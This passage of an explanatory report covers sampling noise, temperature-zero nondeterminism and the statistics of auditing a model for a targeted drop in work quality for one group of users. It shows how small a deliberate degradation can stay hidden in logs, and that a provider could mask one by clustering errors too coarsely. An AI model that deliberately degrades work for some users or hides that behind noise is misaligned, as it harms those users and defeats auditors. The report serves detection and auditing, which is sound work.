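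This evidence is limited because a temperature of 0.2 still leaves some randomness, and because the comparisons were between different models rather than between two group labels given to one model. Wang's formula for predicting total noise from accuracy held at low temperature, except when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Many current models do this, so the exchange may be less exact for them.

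Wang found a similar effect by accident. Llama models running on vLLM, a program for serving language models, gave more repeatable answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings, and had more between-prompt noise than other models. An auditor who doesn't check how often repeated answers differ could mistake such a fault for a real difference in task difficulty.

### Fixing the seed

A fixed seed also makes outcomes repeatable, but the model still samples at its ordinary temperature, and the seed determines which of its possible runs occurs. For the login form, about 90% of seeds lead to a pass and 10% to a failure.

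This is why a fixed seed preserves the mean, as Wang noted. But a single fixed seed doesn't reduce the noise. Each task still has one outcome, and the total variance across tasks of these kinds is still 0.2475, all of which now looks like task variation.

Seeds are useful because a checker can change them. Running each task with K different seeds reduces noise as much as other repeated sampling does, and another person can in principle reproduce every run. The checker should choose the seeds before seeing any results, because a developer who tried 20 seeds and reported only the most favourable could make a drop look smaller than it is, and an accuser could make it look larger. Using the same seeds under two group labels may also make a comparison more precise, but only if the two versions of the prompt lead to similar text.

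Seeds are less dependable in commercial services than on a checker's own computer. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that with a fixed seed the model makes a "best effort" to repeat its response, but this isn't guaranteed, and changing the model or settings such as the temperature can alter the output. OpenAI promises mostly identical outputs if the seed, the other settings and the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the model weights and computing setup behind a response, and it can change a few times a year when OpenAI updates its systems. Wang calls both seeds and low temperatures brittle because they suppress noise only while the model stays exactly the same.

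### Reading the probabilities directly

When the whole answer is one token, such as "true" or the letter of a multiple-choice option, a checker can remove the within-prompt variance without limiting the model to a single answer. The probability that the model assigns to the correct token is the expected score, so the checker can use it directly. A question that the model would get right in 70% of runs then scores 0.7 instead of 1 or 0.

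Miller recommends this method where possible. In the example with evenly spread expected scores, it reduces the variance by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer. Unlimited repeated sampling would give the same reduction, but this method takes only one run per question.

Few of the tasks that users care about fit this description. A program has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its security depends on how they work together, so no single token's probability equals the chance of passing a security review. Written-out reasoning causes a similar problem even if the final answer is one letter. The probability of that letter depends on the reasoning the model sampled before it and could differ in another run, so the checker would have to average over many runs.

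An auditor can still ask questions with one-token answers about the same kind of work, such as whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. This would measure very precisely whether a group label affects the model's judgment of code, but it would miss a drop in quality that occurs only in the code the model writes.

### What the services allow

Providers of some leading models no longer let users request greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting and two related settings that restrict which tokens the model can draw. *Claude Fable 5*, the earlier model's page on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

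According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set the temperature or obtain token probabilities only when they turn reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. For those last two models, an outside checker cannot use greedy decoding or obtain next-token probabilities, so repeated sampling is the main way left to reduce noise.

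Google Cloud can return the log probabilities of the chosen token and of up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each step. This is enough for most multiple-choice questions. If the correct answer is not among the listed candidates, the checker knows only that it is less likely than they are.

### What remains of the unlucky-run excuse

Suppose the payment page fails its review and the organisation asks whether this was bad luck. At temperature zero, the provider could run the prompt 20 times and get 20 identical failures. This would show that another run at the same setting would not have helped, but not how well the model usually does on the task, because greedy decoding would repeat the same failure whether the success probability at the ordinary temperature was 40% or zero. If the provider fixed the seed instead, the organisation could still object that another seed might have produced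 a pass.

Twenty separately sampled runs are much more informative. If the true success probability were 40%, 20 failures in a row would occur only about 4 times in 100,000, so bad luck would not be a believable explanation. Bad luck is more plausible when the result is less extreme. At a success probability of 40%, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 11 points, and 100 runs reduce this to about 5. Repeated sampling therefore reduces sampling noise by a known amount, which makes it harder to blame for a poor result, and next-token probabilities eliminate it for one-token answers.

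Greedy decoding can also hide the drop. If a group label lowered the success probability by 0.05 on each of the four tasks, the expected scores would be 0.85, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.15. Each would stay on the same side of 0.5 as before, so under the table's assumption the greedy outcomes would still be 1, 1, 0 and 0. The test would show no drop, although performance had fallen on every task. On a task where the success probability fell from 0.52 to 0.47, the test would show a change from success every time to failure every time.

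Over many tasks, these errors can partly cancel out. In Miller's example with evenly spread expected scores, about 5% of the questions have expected scores between 0.50 and 0.55. A drop of 0.05 on every question would turn those passes into failures, so the greedy average would still fall by about five points. But the whole fall would come from about one question in 20, and the provider could dismiss those few as unusually hard. Repeated sampling would spread the same fall over nearly all the questions, making that explanation much less plausible.

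## Does a language model at temperature zero give the same answer every time?

A language model's answers usually vary even at temperature zero, where it picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. Small rounding differences can change which token scores highest, and those differences depend on what else the server is doing. The fullest account of the cause is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines.

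### From a rounding difference to a different text

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they are added can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

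A model computes each token's raw score through many long sums. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, splitting each sum between several cores is faster but changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the same prompt can get slightly different raw scores at different times.

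In most serving software, the result for one request can depend on how many others the server processes with it. A computation without this dependence is *batch-invariant*. Users don't control the other requests, so the same prompt can get different answers. Thinking Machines found that a common explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, was not the cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would also repeat its output.

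A slight change in the raw scores affects the text only if the two leading tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same sequences alone and in batches of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4.3% of positions where the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the sequences alone a second time changed nothing.

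That is about one token in 500, but one change can alter the rest of the answer. If each token had the same independent chance of changing, about 60% of 500-token answers would contain at least one change.

### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

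The company then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones that always add in the same order. This made all 1,000 answers identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The company had not tried hard to optimise either version.

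Factors other than batch size can change the text. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) tested two other common ways of speeding up a server. In speculative decoding, the software guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them all in one pass. Padding adds filler to a prompt to bring it to a standard length. Neither would affect a greedy answer if the arithmetic were exact. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit formats for storing a model's numbers.

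| What changed | Models | Prompts with a different greedy text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact rerun) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0 of 60 |
| Checking four guessed tokens per pass | Qwen3-0.6B | 60% of 150 |
| Padding the prompt | Qwen3-0.6B | 68% of 150 |
| Processing four prompts together | Qwen3-0.6B | 69% of 150 |
| BF16 replaced by FP16 | Six models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 49–100%, depending on model and test |

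The figures for Qwen3-0.6B cover only the first 128 tokens, and longer answers would differ more often. With speculative decoding, 32% of the texts had changed by token 64 and 60% by token 128. Larger models may behave differently, but a model nearly three times the size had similar rates.

The number format matters because coarser rounding produces more near-ties and larger errors. In a separate comparison, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted how many of 32,640 leading tokens changed when they moved a sequence from a batch of one to a batch of 32.

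| Format | Significant binary digits | Leading tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 320 |
| FP16 | 11 | 45 |
| FP32 | 24 | 0 |

Running a model in FP32 is therefore another way to get repeatable answers, at roughly twice the memory and computation.

An auditor who reran a few prompts and got identical answers could also wrongly conclude that the service always repeats itself. With 256-token sequences, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions. With 512-token sequences, it never changed the gap at any batch size tested, apparently because the software happened to use the same order of addition each time.

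### Whether a different text means a different score

Many of these changes affect only the wording. Khan and Kumar R compared 192 pairs of differing answers to multiple-choice science questions and found that the chosen option differed in only two pairs. On a programming test, Du and colleagues found that only 26% of the programs written by Qwen2.5-3B were identical in the two number formats, but 98% of all the programs had the same test result in both.

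Changing the format affected arithmetic problems more. For the same Qwen model, it turned a right final answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of problems. A change early in a calculation can affect every later step, which may explain the difference. If we treat the two formats as two runs of the same prompt, a 19% disagreement rate corresponds to a within-prompt variance of about 0.095. That is similar to the highest values for GPT-5 in the tests by Mustahsan and colleagues, so rounding alone can produce as much variation as ordinary sampling does on some tasks.

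### Agents on software tasks

Small differences can grow more when a model works as an agent, because it takes many steps and each depends on the last. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect with 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects. The agent tries to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The researchers tested three open-weight models with two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They ran each combination on the full set ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends.

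The table gives the standard deviation of the overall success rate across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

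Temperature zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six cases. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the apparent increases may be due to chance.

These figures understate how much chance affects the result on a single task, because averaging over 500 tasks cancels most of it. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of the tasks in an average run, but it solved about 60% at least once in five runs. If greedy decoding had been repeatable, every run would have solved the same tasks. The standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs implies a within-prompt variance of about 0.14, out of a total of 0.23. By this rough estimate, chance caused more than half of the variation in whether a task was solved.

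Some of that luck may have come from the agents' tools, whose output and timing can also vary. But the runs usually began to differ very early, even at temperature zero. With nano-agent, the median first difference at temperature zero came at token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and token 32 for Qwen3-32B, compared with tokens 5 and 9 at the recommended temperatures.

One task was to make a small addition to Django, a framework for building websites. Two greedy runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. The outputs diverged before either run used a tool, so the tools could not have caused the first difference.

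Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate, from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% with nano-agent, and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's rate hardly changed. If one organisation used DeepSWE-preview at temperature zero and another used it at temperature 1, they could therefore see a gap of 11 points or more without any targeted drop in quality.

### What users can control in late 2026

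Users of the leading hosted models can rarely set the temperature to zero. OpenAI restricts the setting on its reasoning models, and Anthropic has a similar restriction on most of its current models. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a non-default temperature, and its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says both models keep the restriction on Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the setting can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which launched in October 2026 for high-volume work. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts it.

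A request for temperature zero can succeed without the setting taking effect. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A checker who requested temperature zero there would get ordinary sampled answers without any warning.

On some OpenAI models, testers can turn reasoning off in order to set a temperature. But most users of a reasoning model rely on it with reasoning on, and a targeted drop could be larger or smaller with reasoning off.

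Answers can vary even when a hosted service accepts temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 through the hosted service of its developer, Mistral, and the other two models on their own machines with vLLM. The results varied at temperature zero in both setups.

People who run open weights have several ways to make answers repeatable:

- **Batch-invariant kernels.** Thinking Machines published its kernels along with a demonstration of vLLM in a deterministic mode. Khan and Kumar R cite later measurements in which such kernels added up to 56% to the total running time.
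- **A fixed setup.** Du and colleagues used PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with its standard settings for reproducibility. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit within each number format, though not between formats.
- **Passes of a fixed size.** Khan and Kumar R made every pass after the first process five token positions, filling unused ones with a dummy token. Speculative and ordinary decoding then gave identical texts on all 100 prompts.

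Methods that need less computation reduce the problem but don't solve it. Du and colleagues recalculated the final scores in FP32 only when the top two tokens were almost tied. On one type of chip, this raised the share of prompts that produced identical text in BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed the model by less than 4%, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to leave a wider gap between the scores of the top two tokens. The share of arithmetic answers that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

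None of these methods produces the one true greedy answer. In Khan and Kumar R's test, 66 of the 100 fixed-size texts differed from those the model produced one token at a time. The one-token method was no closer to an FP32 calculation than the alternatives, so treating it as the standard is a convention.

### Bad luck on a hosted model

Chance remains a plausible excuse for almost any single poor answer from a hosted model. The leading reasoning models sample their tokens, and users cannot turn this off. Even where a service accepts temperature zero, other people's requests can change the answer, including whether a payment page passes its security review. The user cannot see or recreate those requests.

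Noise becomes a weaker excuse for a drop in quality as results accumulate. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 1.8 points, which would give the difference between two full runs of the 500 tasks a standard error of about 2.5 points. Chance could easily produce a two-point gap on the same tasks but would hardly ever produce a ten-point one. The researchers calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gap takes about nine full runs of each agent at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points.

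Rounding errors don't depend on whom the work is for, so they should not favour either group if the server treats both groups' requests alike. It may treat them differently if one group sends most of its requests at busy times, or if the provider sends that group's requests to servers with a different number format or different software. Khan and Kumar R cite a comparison of five serving programs in which changing only the program shifted test scores by up to 16.6 points, with the same weights and hardware. An auditor can guard against this by sending all the prompts from one account over the same period, alternating the two group labels. That would also hide any drop that depends on the customer's account and not on the prompt, so testing from each group's own account is a useful second check.

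### Bad luck with open weights

Someone running open weights at temperature zero can rule out the claim that another run would have gone better, provided the setup stays fixed and the software either is batch-invariant or processes requests one at a time. If the payment page fails its review under those conditions, it will fail every time. Repeating the same output doesn't average out the noise, so the checker still needs sampled runs with many seeds. Unlike with a hosted model, other people can replay each of those runs exactly.

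Auditors can reproduce an answer from the logs only on a matching setup. Du and colleagues point out that an audit machine with a different number format may fail to do so. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that anyone has altered the model or the logs, unless the auditor knows that the number format, hardware, software version and batching were the same.

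## How small a drop goes unnoticed when each group brings its own tasks?

An observer with only logs has to compare pass rates on different tasks. A drop smaller than the noise in that comparison will usually go unnoticed.

### The standard error of the gap

Suppose each group has n independent tasks and the model runs each one K times. The two groups' tasks are unrelated, so the variances of their averages add up. This puts a factor of 2 into the earlier formula for a single average:

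standard error of the gap = √[2 × (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n]

The smallest detectable drop is about 2.8 times this figure. If the groups differ in size, Miller calculates each group's standard error separately and takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

For example, a model that passes 80% of tasks has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the ICC is 0.75, close to the median on the LeetCode problems, the between-prompt variance is 0.12 and the within-prompt variance is 0.04. Each group in this example has 500 tasks.

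| Decoding | Variance per task | Smallest detectable drop | Tasks per group needed to detect a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled run | 0.16 | 7.1 points | 6,270 |
| Greedy decoding, mean unchanged | 0.16 | 7.1 points | 6,270 |
| Five sampled runs | 0.128 | 6.3 points | 5,020 |
| Unlimited sampled runs | 0.12 | 6.1 points | 4,700 |

Removing all the sampling noise therefore lowers the limit by only one point, because most of the variance comes from which tasks each group submitted. Greedy decoding doesn't lower the limit, because it turns the within-prompt variance into between-prompt variance. The formula treats the two groups' variances as equal, but a pass rate that had fallen to 73% would vary slightly more, which raises the one-run limit to about 7.5 points.

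Reruns help more when the ICC is lower. By Wang's approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging many runs at a pass rate of 50% reduces the standard error of an unpaired difference from 6 points to 4. The smallest detectable drop therefore falls from about 17 points to 11.

For a fixed number of answers, new tasks reduce the standard error more than reruns do. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs, assuming that the between-prompt variance is five times the within-prompt variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. In the example above, with 2,500 answers per group, the smallest detectable drop is 3.2 points if the answers come from 2,500 different tasks and 6.3 points if they come from 500 tasks run five times each.

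Retries of the same task in the logs don't count as new tasks. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), with 20 tasks run 20 times each, counting each run as a new task gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3.

A provider that can compare one group with all its other customers can detect smaller drops, because the larger side contributes almost no noise. With 500 tasks from the group and a practically unlimited number from everyone else, the smallest detectable drop in the example is 5.0 points instead of 7.1.

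### More tasks, more spoiled work

The smallest detectable drop is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The number of *spoiled tasks*, those that fail only because of the group they are for, is the drop multiplied by the number of tasks. The number of spoiled tasks that can go undetected therefore grows with the square root of the number of tasks.

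| Tasks per group | Smallest detectable drop | Spoiled tasks at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.1 points | 35 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 points | 112 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 points | 354 |
| 500,000 | 0.22 points | 1,120 |

Whether larger logs protect a group depends on the harm it fears. A drop of 0.22 points hardly affects overall productivity, which depends on the rate of spoiled programs. But if a single insecure program is enough to let an attacker in, the number of spoiled programs matters, and a large organisation could have far more of them than a small one before it could detect a problem in its logs.

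A drop can also be severe but confined to one kind of task. Suppose payment pages make up 2% of each group's work and the model fails every one it writes for the second group. That group's overall pass rate falls by only 1.6 points, far below the limit for 500 tasks. An analyst who looked only at payment pages would find about eight passes out of ten for one group and none out of ten for the other, a split that chance would produce about 7 times in 10,000. An analyst who didn't know which kind of task was affected might have to check 50 kinds, and would then see a false alarm this strong in up to about 3.5% of audits.

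Small subsets also need different statistical methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Position* (2025) against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. Wang adds that with 100 questions the approximation's errors are significant only for extreme results. For related groups of tasks, *Position* offers a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success probability, drawn from a common distribution that the analyst estimates from the data.

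### Tasks from the same organisation

The formulas so far assume that every task is an independent draw, but tasks from one organisation resemble each other. They may concern the same software, use the same programming language and start from the same system prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a shared prompt alone can make results correlated. When a model answered each question independently, Ali detected no tendency for particular questions to be right or wrong together. That tendency appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt.

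Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for such links. A cluster is a set of related tasks, and the formula adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same cluster:

clustered standard error = √[ordinary standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different tasks in one cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If tasks in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the tasks are unrelated, the products cancel out.

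The threefold increase that Miller found on one reading test was the largest among the three tests. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages. The largest ratio, 3.05, would raise the smallest detectable drop in the 500-task example from 7.1 points to almost 22, the same as with about 54 independent tasks per group.

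Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With m tasks from each organisation, it is

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × organisation share

The organisation share is the fraction of total variance that lies between organisations. Like the ICC used so far, it is an intraclass correlation, but it measures how alike an organisation's tasks are rather than how alike a task's runs are. Even a tiny share matters when m is large. The next table assumes 20 organisations in each group and an organisation share of 1%, again for illustration.

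| Tasks per group | Detectable drop if tasks were independent | Detectable drop with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.1 points | 7.9 points |
| 5,000 | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.71 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 points |

Lowering the limit below 3.5 points requires more organisations, not just more tasks from the same 20. Hemming and colleagues found a similar limit when planning a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 midwifery teams on each side. The trial was meant to detect a rise from 40% to 50%, but if 7% of the variance lay between teams, the smallest detectable rise was 12 points, however many mothers took part. The limit is higher with very few clusters. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that with five clusters on each side, a trial can't reach 80% power to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard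 deviation once more than 1.9% of the variance lies between clusters. In the running example, an effect of that size is ten points.

Detection is hardest for a single organisation that suspects it is the target. An organisation share of 1% means that organisations' expected pass rates have a standard deviation of 4 points even without targeting. One organisation would have to fall about 11 points below the average of many others to be reliably distinguished from an ordinary organisation with harder work. Miller's formula can't supply this figure from that organisation's logs if the whole organisation is one cluster, because the distances from its own average add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The analyst needs data from other organisations to learn how much pass rates usually differ.

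*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) recommends clustering standard errors if researchers sampled whole clusters or if whole clusters received the same treatment. In logs, an organisation's name normally appears on all of its tasks, so the second condition holds. It would not hold if an auditor drew tasks at random and assigned a label to each one separately.

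Clustering standard errors without a reason can make a real drop look like noise. In a simulation by Abadie and colleagues, sampling and treatment were both random for each individual, so the ordinary standard error of 0.004 was correct, but the clustered one was 0.100, 25 times as large. A provider could hide a drop this way by grouping tasks more coarsely than the design justifies. The analyst should therefore choose the clusters based on how the tasks and labels arose, before comparing the standard errors.

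### When one group's work is harder

Larger standard errors account for chance differences in difficulty, but one group's tasks may also be consistently harder, and collecting longer logs doesn't remove that difference. Statisticians call this *confounding*, because the effect of the label is mixed with the effect of the tasks.

Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. A group that brings longer tasks would therefore see more failures even without a targeted drop. The data came from real conversations in November 2025, but Anthropic measured success by asking Claude about the transcripts rather than checking each result against an answer key.

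Organisations also bring their own software harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across tests, where 1 means full agreement. A model can therefore suit one organisation's harness better than another's. Adding similar tasks hardly helps with this either. Even infinitely many would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on the same scale, because each test covered only two or three harnesses.

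Search engines provide a close precedent for an audit from logs alone. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) examined 32 million results pages that Bing had shown to users in the United States. Older users appeared better served than younger ones on all four measures, such as how often users had to rephrase a search. But the raw gap could have come entirely from differences in what the two groups searched for. Navigational queries, which look for a particular website, made up 30% of older users' searches and 13% of younger users' searches, while rare searches were more common among younger users.

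An analyst who can't measure difficulty can at least calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced for this purpose. If one group's failure rate is R times the other's, then

E-value = R + √[R × (R − 1)]

The E-value measures how strong a hidden difference in tasks would have to be to explain the whole gap between two groups' failure rates. For failure rates of 27% and 20%, the ratio is 1.35 and the E-value is about 2.0. Work on old, undocumented code could explain that gap if it were twice as common in the group that failed more often and doubled the failure rate. For rates of 22% and 20%, the E-value is only 1.4. It is easy to imagine two organisations' work differing that much, so a small gap in logs is weak evidence of a targeted drop even when it is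 highly statistically significant.

### Matching and adjusting

Matching compares only tasks that both groups submitted in nearly the same form. Mehrotra and colleagues kept only navigational queries that every age group had made at least ten times, and only cases where users saw the same results and settled on the same one. Most of the differences between age groups then disappeared, so the search engine was probably not the main cause of the original gap.

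Matching left 1.2 million results pages, less than 4% of the total, and 19,000 of the original 16 million distinct queries. If it kept the same share of an organisation's 500 tasks as it did of results pages, about 19 would remain. The smallest detectable drop would then be roughly 18 points if each pair of tasks were equally difficult, and 36 points if matching did nothing to equalise difficulty. The surviving tasks are also the common ones, so the comparison would miss a drop on unusual work that only one group does.

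The alternative is to keep all the tasks and adjust for their difficulty with a statistical model. Mehrotra and colleagues did this with a sample of 1.4 million results pages, allowing for each query's topic and estimated difficulty. Older users still scored slightly higher, especially on the hardest queries. The researchers did not conclude that the engine served older users better, because people who type the same words may want different things. Similarly, two prompts asking for a login form can come with very different requirements for the rest of the system.

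If the analyst estimates difficulty from the suspected model's own scores, a targeted drop on tasks that only one group submits will make those tasks look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the drop too. Mehrotra and colleagues ranked queries within each age group and averaged the ranks, which avoids favouring one group but works only for queries that several groups make. A measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as task length or an expert's rating, is safer.

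Such outside measures predict success only moderately well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often small open-weight models would solve each of about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the problems perfectly.

| Predictor | Correlation with the model's success rate | Variance explained, roughly |
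|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 0.19–0.30 | 4–9% |
| Words in the question | 0.25–0.47 | 6–22% |
| The model's internal state before answering | 0.40–0.64 | 16–41% |

The values in the last column are approximate because they are squares of rank correlations. At the upper value, adjusting for the words would lower the smallest detectable drop in the running example from 7.1 points to about 6.5, but would leave most of the differences in difficulty uncorrected. The model's internal state predicts difficulty better than the words do, but reading it requires access to the weights. If the prompt named the group, the internal state could also reflect the group as well as the task.

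The researchers tested only GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. As it reasoned more, all three predictors became weaker, and the difficulty of tasks for the model diverged further from their difficulty for students. Human difficulty ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a current reasoning model.

### Another model as a yardstick

A second model can measure difficulty more directly by attempting the same tasks. If it also does worse on the second group's tasks, those tasks are probably harder. The analyst subtracts a multiple of the second model's gap from the first model's gap:

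adjusted gap = gap in the tested model − λ × gap in the yardstick model

The multiplier λ is the covariance of the two models' scores divided by the variance of the yardstick's scores. Statisticians call the yardstick a control variate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the standard result that this λ leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance, where r is the correlation between the two quantities. The same fraction of the between-prompt variance remains if r is the correlation between the two models' expected scores. At r = 0.8, the between-prompt variance in the example would fall from 0.12 to 0.043, and the smallest detectable drop with one run of the tested model would fall from 7.1 points to 5.1.

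*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses the same method to compare models, reducing the number of human judgments needed by a fraction r². The method would reduce the number of tasks an observer of logs needs by the same fraction.

Measured correlations between models are often lower than 0.8. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same 500 everyday calculations. The correlations between their right-or-wrong scores were about 0.40 to 0.65. At those values, the smallest detectable drop in the example would be 5.4 to 6.5 points, and detecting a two-point drop would take about 3,600 to 5,300 tasks per group.

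Those correlations come from single runs, so random variation between runs weakens them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared small models' errors in estimating unknown quantities. Errors on the same question correlated at 0.59 between single answers from different models and at 0.83 between the models' average answers. The second figure was only 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions, so averaging may increase the correlation less than it first appears.

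Averaging the yardstick's runs also keeps the adjustment from being too small. Suppose every task is exactly as hard for the yardstick as for the tested model, and both have an ICC of 0.75. With one run each, λ is 0.75. If the second group's tasks are hard enough to lower both pass rates by 4 points, the adjustment removes only 3 and leaves a false drop of 1 point. With many runs of the yardstick, λ approaches 1 and the false drop shrinks toward zero.

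The yardstick may also share the fault being tested for. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. If both models do worse work for the same group, the adjustment will subtract part of the real drop. A model from another developer is less likely to share the fault, but it may also differ more in which tasks it does badly, so the adjustment would remove less noise. Removing the group label from the yardstick's prompts keeps it from reacting to the group, unless the task itself reveals the group.

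Mehrotra and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they found the same slight advantage for older users in a competitor of Bing. They thought unmeasured differences between the age groups were the more likely explanation, since the two companies had developed their search engines independently, but the same bias in both engines would also have produced this pattern.

A yardstick also requires the text of both groups' tasks, which a single organisation rarely has. A provider or a trusted auditor could run the comparison on the organisation's behalf. Anyone who can rerun the tasks on the suspected model can use a paired comparison instead.

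### A user with a single answer

One failed answer is equally weak evidence here and in the login form example, because a 7.1-point drop makes a failure only 1.36 times as likely. Even a user who knew the normal pass rate for exactly this kind of work would need about 300 answers, on average, to go from thinking a targeted drop was 1% likely to thinking it was 50% likely.

A single failure can be statistically significant if failures are normally rare, but this is of limited use for detecting a drop. If the normal failure rate is 2%, one failure on a single task is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If a drop doubled that rate to 4%, 96% of affected users would still see no failure on a single task, and 2% of unaffected users would get a false alarm.

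The content of an answer can be more informative than its score. Wang notes that a right-or-wrong mark extracts just one bit of information from what may be a long piece of work. Suppose a program lacks a password check that the model normally omits once in 1,000 programs, but would omit once in 20 under the suspected drop. The omission is 50 times as likely with the drop, so it would raise a 1% suspicion to about 34%. This inference requires the user to know both rates and to have chosen the feature before reading the code, since almost any long program has something unusual in it.

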